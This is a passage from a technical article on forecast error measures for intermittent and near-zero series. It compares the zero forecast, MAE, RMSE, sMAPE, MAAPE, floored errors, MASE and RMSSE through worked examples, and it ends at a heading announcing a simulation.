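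The sRMSE may no longer favour the mean if an evaluator takes the root for each window and then averages. Suppose that the low level of 10 has a probability of 60%, so that the mean is 26. Sales are constant within each window, so the RMSE of a flat forecast is the distance between the forecast and the level, and the average RMSE is lowest at 10. Averaging the scaled squared errors over all windows before taking the root makes 26 the best forecast again.

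Pooled measures such as ND and NRMSE divide by a single total of the outcomes across the whole dataset, so they rank forecasts within that dataset in the same order as the unscaled error. If the dataset contains one low and one high window of equal length, all three forecasts in the table have an ND of 67%, while the NRMSE is 67% for a forecast of 30 and 94% for a forecast of 10.

The incentive to forecast low can return when a benchmark averages ND over several datasets or days, because each ND has its own total in the denominator. The effect should be negligible with thousands of unrelated series, because their total is almost predictable. It may be noticeable if all the series rise and fall together, as the output of neighbouring solar farms does.

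### The zero forecast

With a safe divisor, an absolute error still favours the median, and the median of an intermittent series is often zero. Suppose that a share $p_0$ of months have no sales and that the mean over all months is $m$. For a flat forecast $f$ no larger than the smallest possible sale, the error is $f$ in an empty month and $y-f$ in any other month, so

$$E|Y-f| = p_0 f + m - (1-p_0)f = m + (2p_0-1)f.$$

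If more than half the months have no sales, $2p_0-1$ is positive and every increase in the forecast raises the expected error. The best forecast for a product that sells in 40% of months is therefore zero, whether it sells 1,000 units in each of those months or only one.

*Time series of counts*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, prints three years of monthly sales of a rarely used lubricant, which come from a consulting project for an oil company:

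| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hyndman used the same product in his 2006 *Foresight* article, with 24 months of sales for fitting and 12 for testing. Sales averaged 1.33 units a month over the first two years, and 17 of those 24 months had no sales. In the third year, the average fell to 0.5 units a month.

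The next table compares four flat forecasts for the third year. One comes from Croston's method, which smooths the size of the sales and the interval between them separately, then divides the size by the interval. At the end of year 2, with the textbook's settings, it forecasts 1.36 units a month. The forecast of 0.5 is the actual mean of the third year, which nobody could have known in advance.

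| Monthly forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAE / in-sample mean | RMSE / in-sample mean | MAE / test mean | RMSE / test mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 38% | 75% | 100% | 200% |
| 0.5 (hindsight) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 50% | 65% | 133% | 173% |
| 1.33 (in-sample mean) | 1.11 | 1.20 | 83% | 90% | 222% | 240% |
| 1.36 (Croston) | 1.14 | 1.22 | 85% | 92% | 227% | 244% |

Zero has the lowest MAE, even against a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the coming year's average. Neither divisor changes the order.

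Zero also has a lower RMSE than the in-sample mean and Croston's method, because sales fell by more than half and forecasts based on the first two years were far too high. The MSE of a flat forecast $f$ over the third year is $0.75+(f-0.5)^2$, so any forecast between 0 and 1 has a lower RMSE than zero does. By contrast, zero would have had a lower MAE than the two historical forecasts even if sales had not fallen, provided that most months still had no sales.

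The zero forecast also scores very differently under the two divisors. Its MAE equals the test-window mean, so its WAPE is 100% whenever anything sells. A WAPE above 100% therefore means that a zero forecast would have had a lower absolute error. The sMAE has no such fixed reference point, because the zero forecast's sMAE is the test-window mean divided by the in-sample mean. Here that is 38%, which a reader could easily mistake for a respectable score on a difficult product, and it gets lower the faster sales decline.

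When demand is stable, squared errors favor a forecast of average demand over a forecast of zero. Modern Forecasting simulated 150 periods in which demand occurred 40% of the time and averaged about 30 units when it did. Using the average of the first 100 periods to forecast the last 50 gave an MAE of 15.4, compared with 12.4 for a forecast of zero. The MSE reversed the order, with 265 for the average and 418 for zero.

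On real stock data, RMSE as well as MAE can favor a forecast of zero. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, compared methods on a large dataset from the Royal Air Force. According to Prestwich and colleagues, in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, the published version of the study shows that both measures ranked zero above exponential smoothing and a moving average, and ranked Croston's method lower still. A store that ordered parts according to the zero forecast would never have any to issue. Teunter and Duncan concluded that the usual errors per period are not appropriate for intermittent demand. They also let each method set the stock levels and compared the intended level of service with the level achieved. Croston's method and bootstrapping, which resamples past demand, performed clearly better than the other methods on this test.

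### A score that doesn't notice the model

The preference for zero can also hide differences between good models. An example appears in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026), a study of whether Chronos, a family of forecasting models pretrained on a large collection of public series, scores better on series that were in its training data. The test data were daily rainfall records from American weather stations, only some of which were in the training data. Each model saw 512 days of a record and forecast the next 64.

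Yang and colleagues tested four versions of Chronos, from 20 million to 709 million parameters, on about 1,650 such stretches of rainfall. About 73% of the days were dry, so every model's median forecast was zero on most days. They computed MASE from the median forecast, so when that forecast was zero, the score depended only on the rainfall. The 46-million-parameter model had an average MASE of 0.6398, the same to four decimal places as an all-zero forecast would have had. The smallest model's MASE exactly matched each larger model's on at least 97% of the stretches.

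Changing the divisor would not have helped, because the problem is in the numerator. Dividing by the test window's mean rainfall would have given a WAPE of 100% for every window in which some rain fell and the median forecast was zero throughout.

They also computed the weighted quantile loss, which scores nine quantiles of the forecast distribution, from 10% to 90%, and divides by total rainfall. In the version they used, forecasting zero for quantile $q$ when $y$ falls gives a loss of $2qy$. The nine values of $q$ average 0.5, so the average loss is $y$ and an all-zero forecast scores exactly 1. Although the upper quantiles should show how much rain is possible, the models' median score was 1.0000, and 91% of the scores lay between 0.99 and 1.01.

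The models did differ in cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the values that occur. On the stations in the training data, it fell from 141.4 for the smallest model to 130.7 for the largest. Over the 65 values scored in each stretch, this means that the largest model gave the observed values about 18% more probability than the smallest on average (as a geometric mean). Cross-entropy also gave a usable answer to the original question. The stretches from the training data were slightly harder to forecast, and after an adjustment for this difficulty, any advantage from having seen them was probably below about 5% to 6%.

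Cross-entropy is not a neutral measure here, because Chronos is trained to minimise it and Yang and colleagues chose it as their main measure only after seeing how the others behaved. It also depends heavily on the weather, with the share of dry days explaining 94% of its variation between stretches, but it did change with the model. MASE was 5.2% higher for the stations in the training data than for the others, a difference that existed before any model made a forecast. Someone who looked only at MASE could have mistaken wetter test periods for worse forecasts. Yang and colleagues therefore advise checking that a measure changes when the model does before quoting it. Scoring an all-zero forecast alongside the models is a simple way to check this.

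### Which forecast should win?

In *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* (2016), Kolassa calls the MAE, MASE and WAPE "inherently unsuitable for count data". In his slides from the same year, *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, he advises anyone who must report one of these measures to report the average signed error as well, which exposes a forecast that is always too low. He recommends choosing a point forecast by its MSE, RMSE or scaled RMSE. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) follow that advice in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* by using the RMSSE, as the M5 competition did.

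Kolassa would prefer people to forecast the full distribution and score that, because he doesn't think a better point forecast solves the whole problem. He compares two products whose daily sales both have a mean of 0.4 units and a median of 0. One follows a Poisson distribution and the other a negative binomial, which has a longer tail. Neither MAE nor MSE gives a reason to forecast them differently, but the second product is about 34 times as likely to sell more than three units in a day, which matters a great deal when setting safety stock.

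Prestwich and colleagues keep the point forecast and replace the outcome. Their mean-based measures compare each forecast with the mean of the process that generates demand, instead of with the demand that happened to occur. If a part has a 20% chance of selling one unit each month, a forecast of 0.2 has no error, whether or not the part sells. They tested the idea on 100,000 simulated periods of such demand:

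| Measure | Exponential smoothing | Croston's method | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.201 |
| MSE | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.202 |
| Mean-based MAE | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| Mean-based MSE | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.041 |

Prestwich and colleagues take as an axiom that a valid measure must rank Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and a forecast of zero last. MAE fails this test and the other three measures pass. They concede that some researchers will reasonably reject the axiom, and judging measures by whether they confirm a ranking fixed in advance is somewhat circular.

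On these data, the mean-based MSE adds little to the ordinary MSE. Demand in each period is independent of past demand, so the expected squared error is the variance of demand plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The variance is 0.16 for every method, and subtracting it from the MSEs in the table gives nearly the mean-based values. The mean-based version makes the differences between methods easier to see, but it should rank them in the same order.

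The rankings did differ in an experiment where demand came in streaks. Each month was either 0 or 1, with a 30% chance of switching from one month to the next, so the chance of demand was 70% after a month with demand and 30% after an empty one. Ordinary MSE put exponential smoothing ahead of Croston's method (0.245 against 0.264). Prestwich and colleagues count this as a failure of MSE, but the fault seems to lie with their measure. Exponential smoothing picks up some of the streak pattern, while the mean-based measures compare every forecast with the long-run mean of 0.5. A forecaster who knew the process would forecast 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the previous month, and have an MSE of 0.21, the lowest possible. Her mean-based MSE would be 0.04, worse than the 0.028 for exponential smoothing and the 0.013 for Croston's method.

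A mean that changes from month to month would fix this, and Prestwich and colleagues allow for one. Because that mean is unknown in real data, they suggest estimating it with a moving average of earlier and later observations. The ranking may therefore depend on the window width the evaluator chooses.

Defenders of absolute error can reply that a zero forecast should score best if costs are linear and symmetric. Davydenko and Fildes use the MAE on the explicit assumption that the penalty is proportional to the absolute error. Modern Forecasting generally advises against MAE-based measures for intermittent demand, but accepts them for anyone who wants the median. Suppose demand for a fresh cake is Poisson with a mean of 0.3 a day, and each unsold cake or missed sale costs the baker 1 euro. The baker should then bake none, at an average cost of 0.30 euros a day. Baking one would cost 0.78 euros,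 mostly because it would usually go to waste.

For spare parts, a missed sale and a leftover unit rarely cost the same. If a missed sale costs 10 euros instead of 1, and a leftover unit still costs 1 euro, then stocking nothing costs 3.00 euros a day, stocking one unit costs 1.15 and stocking two costs 1.74. One unit is best, although median demand is 0 and mean demand is 0.3. The planner needs a forecast of a high quantile of demand here, which neither MAE nor RMSE evaluates directly. The mean is still useful for planning over a longer period, because daily means add up to the mean for the whole period. Thirty daily forecasts of 0.3 give the expected monthly demand of 9, whereas thirty daily medians add up to zero.

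We don't yet know how often such distinctions change a practical choice. Koutsandreas and others found broad agreement between measures in their large study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, which ranked methods by their average accuracy. Measures can easily agree when the rival forecasts all estimate roughly the middle of a fairly symmetric distribution. For the lubricant's twelve months of sales, though, a forecast of 0 gives the lowest MAE and a forecast of 0.5 gives the lowest RMSE, so an evaluator has to tell the forecasters which of the two to aim for.

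## Repairs to the denominator

Evaluators who want a percentage even for series near zero often repair the formula instead of choosing another measure. Some repairs change the divisor, some limit the ratio, and some leave out the periods that cause trouble. Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios proposed another repair in 2025.

The next table applies the main repairs to a forecast that is always one unit too high. The observed values are 100, 1, 0.1 and 0, so the forecasts are 101, 2, 1.1 and 1.

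| Repair | Observed 100 | Observed 1 | Observed 0.1 | Observed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (percentage error) | 1% | 100% | 1,000% | infinite |
| Add 0.1 to the divisor | 1.0% | 91% | 500% | 1,000% |
| Symmetric percentage error | 1.0% | 67% | 167% | 200% |
| Arctangent, in radians | 0.010 | 0.785 | 1.471 | 1.571 |
| Winsorise at 200% | 1% | 100% | 200% | 200% |
| Trim above 200% | 1% | 100% | left out | left out |
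| Drop zero observations | 1% | 100% | 1,000% | left out |
| Floor of 0.5 | 1% | 100% | 200% | 200% |
| Suilin's modified symmetric error | 1.0% | 65% | 154% | 182% |
| Divide by the largest possible error | 1.3% for all four together | | | |

### A small added constant

*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, suggests adjusting MAPE with a small constant when observed values are close to zero. With a constant $c$, the score for one period is

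$$\frac{|e|}{|y|+c}.$$

When the observed value is zero, this equals $|e|/c$, so a smaller constant gives a larger score. Suppose 999 forecasts each have an error of 10%, and one forecast misses by 1 when the outcome is zero. The average is about 10,000,000% with $c = 10^{-8}$ and about 100,000% with $c = 10^{-6}$. The other 999 forecasts contribute only about 10 percentage points to either average.

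A larger constant $c$ limits the inflation of percentage errors near zero but lowers every other score, because it multiplies each percentage error by $|y|/(|y|+c)$. For example, the percentage error is halved when the observed value equals $c$. The constant must also be added to the absolute value, since adding 0.1 to a signed observation of −0.1 makes the denominator zero.

### The symmetric percentage error

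The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) adds the size of the forecast to the divisor:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{200\,|e_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|f_{T+h}|}.$$

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is called symmetric because swapping the forecast and the outcome doesn't change the score. The score can't exceed 200%, because sMAPE divides the absolute error by half the sum of the absolute values of the forecast and the outcome, and the error is never larger than that sum. Hewamalage and colleagues write that most early forecasting competitions relied heavily on sMAPE.

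If the observed value is zero, the absolute error is $|f|$ and the ratio becomes $200\,|f|/|f|$, so any non-zero forecast scores 200%, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. A forecast also scores 200% whenever it and the outcome have opposite signs. A forecast of 0.1 for an outcome of −0.1 scores 200%, while a forecast of 3 for an outcome of 1 scores only 100%. sMAPE is therefore a poor choice for a series that crosses zero.

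The M3 competition's version of sMAPE had no absolute values in the denominator, since all its series were positive. On a series with negative values, that formula gives −1,000% for a forecast of 2 and an outcome of −3, and software that minimizes the score would rank this forecast above a perfect one.

sMAPE also treats errors in the two directions unequally, slightly favouring high forecasts. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. For the earlier example of values spread evenly between 10 and 50, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is about 30.5, compared with 22.4 for MAPE and a median of 30. sMAPE therefore removes most of MAPE's bias for a series well above zero, which may explain its popularity, but it doesn't help at zero.

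### Arctangents, winsorising and trimming

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, treat the percentage error as an angle. In a right-angled triangle with sides $|y|$ and $|e|$, the ratio $|e|/|y|$ is a slope, and its arctangent is the corresponding angle. The mean arctangent absolute percentage error is

$$\text{MAAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\arctan\left(\frac{|e_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|}\right).$$

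The angle is close to the ratio when errors are small (0.197 for an error of 20%). It never exceeds $\pi/2$, about 1.57, so large errors get similar scores. If the outcome is 1, a miss of 5 scores 1.37 and a miss of 50 scores 1.55. At an observed zero, every non-zero forecast scores $\pi/2$.

MAAPE also keeps much of MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. For the values between 10 and 50, the forecast that minimizes MAAPE is about 24.5. A forecast of zero scores 0.785 on any positive outcome, while a forecast that is far too high can score almost twice that.

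Winsorising replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, and trimming removes the value. Suppose method A has an error of 10% on 19 products and 1,000% on a twentieth, while method B has an error of 12% on all 20.

| Treatment | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 12% |
| Winsorise at 200% | 19.5% | 12% |
| Winsorise at 40% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Trim each method's largest error | 10% | 12% |

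Method A wins whenever the limit is below 50%. Whether it should depends on the twentieth product, where the miss could be one unit on sales of 0.1 or a thousand units on sales of 100. Both are errors of 1,000%, so no limit on the percentage can separate them. Trimming each method's own largest errors has the further drawback that the two averages may cover different products.

### Why these repairs share a fault

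sMAPE, MAAPE and the winsorised percentage error all give the same score to every non-zero forecast of a zero. A better formula of the same kind would not avoid this. Take any score that depends only on one forecast and one outcome, and that stays the same when the unit changes. Suppose the outcome is zero and the forecast is 1 kilogram. In grams, the outcome is still zero but the forecast is 1,000, and the score must not change. So forecasts of 1 and 1,000 score the same, and since the conversion factor could be any positive number, all positive forecasts do.

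To judge whether an error is small or large, the evaluator needs a scale other than the actual value for the period being scored. The scale can come from other periods in the test window (as in WAPE), the series' history, a benchmark's errors, or a number the evaluator chooses.

### Floors

A floor is a number of the last kind. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the relative total absolute error (RTAE), which Wong introduced in 2019:

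$$\text{RTAE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\max\left(C,\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}|\right)}.$$

When the mean of the test window is above $C$, the floored score is the WAPE. Below $C$, it is the MAE divided by $C$. Unlike an added constant, a floor therefore leaves ordinary scores unchanged, and the score still depends on the size of the error when the mean is zero. In the opening table, the floor of 0.5 and winsorising at 200% give identical rows only because every error is 1. If the forecast for the zero value were 0.1 instead of 1, the floor would give 20% and winsorising would still give 200%.

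Suilin combined a floor with the symmetric error when he entered a 2017 contest to forecast visits to Wikipedia pages. The contest used sMAPE, and he explains in *How it works* that he couldn't train a neural network on it directly because of the step at zero. His smoothed version has the term

$$\frac{200\,|e|}{\max(|y|+|f|+\varepsilon,\ 0.5+\varepsilon)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

When the outcome is zero, a forecast of 0.1 now scores 33% and a forecast of 0.5 scores 167%. Above 0.5, the score again changes little with the size of the forecast, from 182% for a forecast of 1 to 199.6% for a forecast of 50. The threshold was reasonable for page visits because they are whole numbers, so the fixed divisor applies only when there were no visits and the forecast was at most 0.5.

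Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020) later used the same constants in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* to evaluate forecasts of Australian electricity data as well as web traffic. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) also uses them, for demand data with values close to zero. The formula printed in the 2026 paper gives half of Suilin's score because it leaves out the division by two in the original denominator.

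The effect of a fixed threshold depends on the units of the data. Suppose a product sells 300 units a month and the forecasts miss by 30 on average. With $C = 0.5$, the RTAE is 10%. If an analyst records the same sales in thousands, the mean is 0.3, which is below the floor, so the denominator becomes 0.5 and the RTAE is 0.03/0.5, or 6%. The floor was half a unit in the first case and 500 units in the second. Hewamalage and colleagues make a similar objection about two series, one that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. They also call Suilin's measure ad hoc, because nobody has worked out which forecast it favours.

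These objections apply to a floor that someone copied from another dataset. They have much less force when $C$ is the smallest level that matters to the user. Take the earlier wholesaler, whose sales fall from 100 tonnes to 0.5 while the forecast misses by 2 tonnes every month. If the smallest delivery is 10 tonnes, missing by 2 tonnes is a fifth of a delivery, whether the month's sales were 2 tonnes or 0.5. Applying the floor month by month gives:

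| Floor | Months below the floor | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 105% |
| 5 tonnes | 2 of 5 | 21% |
| 10 tonnes | 2 of 5 | 13% |
| 20 tonnes | 3 of 5 | 7% |

Halving the floor still raises the result by more than half, and doubling it lowers the result by almost half. An evaluator should therefore choose the floor $C$ before seeing any scores, base it on a quantity in the user's decision, such as a minimum order, and convert it whenever the data change units. Readers need its value, its unit and the reason for it, along with the share of cases below it and the results at half and twice the value. If the ranking of methods changes within that range, the comparison depends on the choice of floor. If the user's decision provides no such quantity, there is little reason to prefer one floor to another.

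### Dividing by the largest possible error

A 2024 proposal from atmospheric science takes the scale from the spread of the data instead. Let $m_f$ and $m_y$ be the means of the forecasts and the observed values over the test window, and $D_f$ and $D_y$ their mean absolute deviations from those means. The triangle inequality gives an upper limit for the MAE, and the proposal divides by it:

$$\frac{\text{MAE}}{|m_f-m_y| + D_f + D_y}.$$

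The corresponding limit for the RMSE is $\sqrt{(m_f-m_y)^2+(s_f+s_y)^2}$, where $s_f$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations. The RMSE reaches this limit when forecasts and outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to the forecasts and the observations doesn't change them, so they are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit and don't depend on how close the series is to zero. But the score is no longer an error relative to the level. For the four values in the opening table it is 1.3%, and without the observation of 100 it is 54%, although every forecast is still one unit too high.

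A more serious problem is that the divisor depends partly on the forecasts being scored. Suppose sales are 0 in one month and 2 in the next. Forecasts of 0.99 and 1.01 have an MAE of 0.99 and a score of 98%, while forecasts of 2.99 and 3.01 have an MAE of 2 and a score of 66%. The second pair has about twice the error but gets the better, lower score because its bias enlarges the divisor. The proposal excludes forecasts that never vary, but this example suggests that nearly flat ones are no safer. The measure therefore suits slow-moving products badly, since their forecasts are usually flat or nearly flat. It is more plausible for monthly rainfall, where a useful forecast has to vary with the weather.

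### Undefined values

When the actual and forecast values are both zero, sMAPE and MAAPE give 0/0, which software handles in different ways. Yohou's *SymmetricMeanAbsolutePercentageError* adds $10^{-8}$ to the denominator by default, and TorchMetrics' *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)* puts a small floor under it, so both give a score of 0. Autopycoin's *SymetricMeanAbsolutePercentageError* lets the user add a constant to zero denominators or leave those cases out. Hugging Face's documentation gives the score for this case as 2, the worst possible.

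The convention can change which method ranks first. In the third year of the lubricant series from the previous section, 8 of the 12 months had no sales, and sales for the year totaled 6 units.

| Monthly forecast | Forecast for the year | sMAPE, 0/0 counts as 0 | sMAPE, 0/0 left out | MAPE, zero months left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 200% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 162% | 162% | 58% |
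| 1 | 12 | 142% | 142% | 17% |

A forecast of zero scores best of the three in one sMAPE column and worst in the other. The forecast that gets the year's total right doesn't score best under any of the conventions.

The last column shows the result of dropping the months with zero sales. A forecast of 1 looks excellent, though it is twice the actual sales, because forecasts for months without sales no longer count toward the error. Hewamalage and colleagues note that some forecasting software drops these months without reporting it.

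Dropping exact zeros also leaves the values just above zero in place. *HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates MAPE only on observations that are not exactly zero, with no added constant. One of its datasets contains electricity prices from five markets, some of them zero or negative. On those prices, a model called TFT had the lowest MAPE of 11 models but only the eighth-lowest MASE. Near-zero prices are a likely reason, although the two measures also differ in other ways.

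### Reporting what is missing

Three papers from 2026 report undefined scores as undefined. One is *HopFormer*, by Zhang, Lee and colleagues. MASE is undefined when the history has no seasonal changes to divide by, and they report that it was defined for 199 of 200 series in one simulated sales dataset and 189 of 198 in a grocery sales dataset. They didn't replace the other series with easier ones, and they kept any MAPE values those series had.

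Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, test whether forecasts respond correctly when a series changes, for example when its trend gets steeper. They divide the error in the forecast's response by the size of the true change, so a tiny change would produce a huge ratio. If the standardised change is below 0.05, they record the score as undefined rather than use an "artificial epsilon" to produce a value. The 0.05 cut-off is still a choice, but it doesn't depend on the unit because they first divide the change by a scale taken from the original series. They count valid cases separately for each measure and compare models only on cases where both can be scored.

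Kazemzadeh and Naderi add that good results on a clean subset of products cannot be generalised to the excluded products without evidence. The excluded products are rarely a random sample. They tend to be new, slow-moving or near the end of their lives, and these are the products that planners are most likely to be left with as unsold stock.

The harm done by an exclusion depends on whether the rule uses the history or the outcome. *HopFormer*'s rule for MASE uses only the history, so it limits the products to which the results apply but gives forecasters no reason to change their forecasts. A rule that uses the outcome does give them a reason, and the exclusion of zeros from MAPE, which *HopFormer* also applies, is an example. When months without sales don't count, the forecast that scores best is for sales in a month when something sells, which is too high for ordinary planning.

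Excluding cases where a model produced no forecast is worse still, because the model could then improve its average by failing on difficult series. Zhang, Lee and colleagues treat any missing forecast as a failed evaluation.

A count of undefined cases shows how many cases the average leaves out, but not how large their forecast errors were. Suppose 240 of 1,000 products sell nothing in the test window. On the other 760, method A has an average WAPE of 50% and method B has 55%. For each of the 240 unsold products, method A forecast 20 units and method B forecast 2. Method A has the better published average, but a shop that stocked these 240 products according to method A's forecasts would have 4,800 units left over, compared with 480 for method B. The error in units is still defined for these products, so the evaluator can report it next to the count.

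## Scaling by past changes: MASE and RMSSE

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average size of the series' past changes instead of by its level. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors and squared changes. Both measures still work when the series is close to zero or crosses it, but they can become very large when the series has hardly changed in the past, because the divisor is then close to zero.

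### The two formulas

Let $m$ be the number of periods in a season, with $m = 1$ for a series without seasonality. Then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{D_m}, \qquad D_m = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=1}^{T-m}|y_{t+m}-y_t|,$$

$$\text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{Q_m}}, \qquad Q_m = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=1}^{T-m}(y_{t+m}-y_t)^2.$$

With $m = 1$, the divisor of MASE is the average absolute change from one period to the next, which is also the in-sample MAE of the naive forecast. For monthly data with a yearly pattern, $m$ is 12, so the divisor is the average absolute change from the same month a year earlier, which is the in-sample MAE of the seasonal naive forecast.

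Product A from the earlier shop example sold 100, 120, 130 and 150 units in the last four months, so the changes were 20, 10 and 20, and their mean is 16.7. The MAE over the next four months was 25, which gives a MASE of 25/16.7 = 1.5. The squared changes average 300 and the squared errors 850, so the RMSSE is $\sqrt{850/300} = 1.68$.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample sales | 100, 120, 130, 150 | 8, 14, 10, 16 |
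| Mean absolute change | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| MAE | 25 | 3 |
| sMAE | 20% | 25% |
| MASE | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| RMSSE | 1.68 | 0.58 |

Product B has the higher error by sMAE, but product A has by far the higher error by MASE. Product B's sales had been changing by 4 to 6 units a month, so missing by 3 was quite good. Product A's sales had been growing fairly steadily, and repeating the previous month's figure would have missed by less than 25 in the past.

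### Moving the zero

If an analyst adds 1,000 to every observation and every forecast, the level rises but the errors stay the same. The changes $y_{t+m} - y_t$ also stay the same, because the 1,000 cancels. The next table shows product A shifted up and down.

| Added to every value | In-sample mean | sMAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,125 | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 125 | 20% | 1.5 |
| −124 | 1 | 2,500% | 1.5 |
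| −125 | 0 | infinite | 1.5 |

The conversion factor from a change of unit also cancels, as it does in sMAE. A temperature forecast therefore has the same MASE in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin, so the ranking of the two towns no longer depends on the temperature scale.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* after testing the existing measures on three real series. These were the lubricant sales, the Disney share returns, and series N0472 from the M3 competition, which contains consecutive observations with the same value. When a value repeats, the naive forecast has zero error, so any measure that divides each error by the naive forecast's error in the same period divides by zero. Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple methods to each series, including the historical mean and the naive forecast, and found so many infinite or undefined results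 that "only the MASE can be used" on all three.

MASE stays finite when a few of the changes are zero, because it averages the changes before dividing, much as WAPE averages the observed values. The claim that only MASE works depends on the measures it was compared with, which were percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast. An sMAE would also have been finite for the lubricant series, whose in-sample mean is 1.33. It would have been a poor choice for the Disney returns, because their mean is close to zero.

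### Histories that barely move

For $m = 1$, the divisor in MASE is zero only if all past values are equal. In the seasonal version, it is also zero if the values differ but repeat exactly every season. Defenders of MASE argue that the divisor can be zero only in the first case, which hardly ever matters in practice. In either version, a divisor close to zero can do as much harm as a divisor of zero.

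Suppose a forecast misses by 5 units in every month of the test window. The next table shows its score after five different histories.

| History | Mean absolute change | sMAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months near 100, changing by 5 a month | 5 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 3 months: 100, 101, 100 | 1 | 5% | 5.0 |
| 18 months at 100, then 18 at 102 | 0.057 | 5% | 87.5 |
| 36 months at 100 | 0 | 5% | infinite |
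| 35 months at zero, one month with 2 sales | 0.114 | 9,000% | 43.8 |

The third row could be a regulated price. It is at 100, far from zero, and has changed once in three years. The sMAE of 5% describes the error fairly, while the MASE of 87.5 mostly reflects how little the price changed in the past. A reader may still want to know that the forecaster missed by 5 on a price that almost never moves, but 87.5 is no more useful for that than 40 or 200. It would also dominate an average over many series.

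With the three-month history, the divisor is the average of only two absolute changes. If monthly changes are independent and normally distributed, the average of $n$ absolute changes has a coefficient of variation of about $0.76/\sqrt{n}$. That is 53% for two changes, 22% for twelve and 13% for 35. Two products with the same underlying behaviour and equally good forecasts can therefore have very different MASEs just because one happened to change little in the first quarter.

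In the last row, the sale counts twice in the divisor because sales rise by 2 units and then fall by 2 units. If the sale had been in the first or last month of the history, it would have counted once and the MASE would have been 87.5. Zeros recorded before a product's launch also shrink the divisor, so the history should start when the product goes on sale.

A level shift just after the forecast origin does not affect the divisor. Suppose a factory uses about 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a month, and this usually changes by 10. Then a production line closes and use falls to 400. A forecast of 1,000 is off by 600, so its MASE is 60. If 99 other factories each have a MASE of 0.9, including this one raises the average MASE from 0.9 to 1.49.

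Later forecasts for the same factory have the opposite problem. Once a 36-month history contains the drop, the mean change is 26.9 instead of 10, so a miss of 10 gives a MASE of 0.37. The RMSSE falls even further, to 0.10, because it squares the drop. Both stay low as long as the drop remains in the history, although the factory is no easier to forecast than before.

### Series that stay close to zero

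Share returns and temperatures in Celsius can have a mean of zero and still change a lot. A series without negative values can't, because a change between two such values is never larger than their sum. If every change is added up over the history, each observation counts at most twice. The mean change is therefore at most about twice the in-sample mean, and

$$\text{MASE} \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sMAE}.$$

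If a slow-moving product has an sMAE of 9,000% because its history lies close to zero, its MASE must be at least about 45 (slightly less if the history is short, as in the table). Switching to MASE stops values from cancelling in the divisor, but the divisor for such a product will still be close to zero.

When sales are rare, sMAE and MASE provide nearly the same information. Over the lubricant's 24-month history, the absolute monthly changes in sales total 58 units, an average of 2.52, which is 1.9 times the mean sales of 1.33. Over the following year, the forecast of zero has an sMAE of 38% and a MASE of 0.20, and the in-sample mean has an sMAE of 83% and a MASE of 0.44. The fall in sales makes both forecasts look better on both measures.

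MASE and RMSSE do behave much better than a ratio to the level when demand is low but stable, and the history is long. Suppose that observations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two of them has variance $2\sigma^2$, so a forecaster who knows the true mean has an RMSSE of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

For Poisson sales, the RMSSE of the best possible forecast does not depend on the sales level. It is 0.71 at both 100 sales a month and 0.01, whereas the RMSE rises from 10% of the level to 1,000%. A planner comparing departments by RMSSE would therefore not mistake slow sales for bad forecasting. But the history must be long enough to contain several sales. A product with a 10% chance of selling each month has an 8% chance of no sales in two years, which would make the divisor zero.

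### A simulation with TimesFM-3

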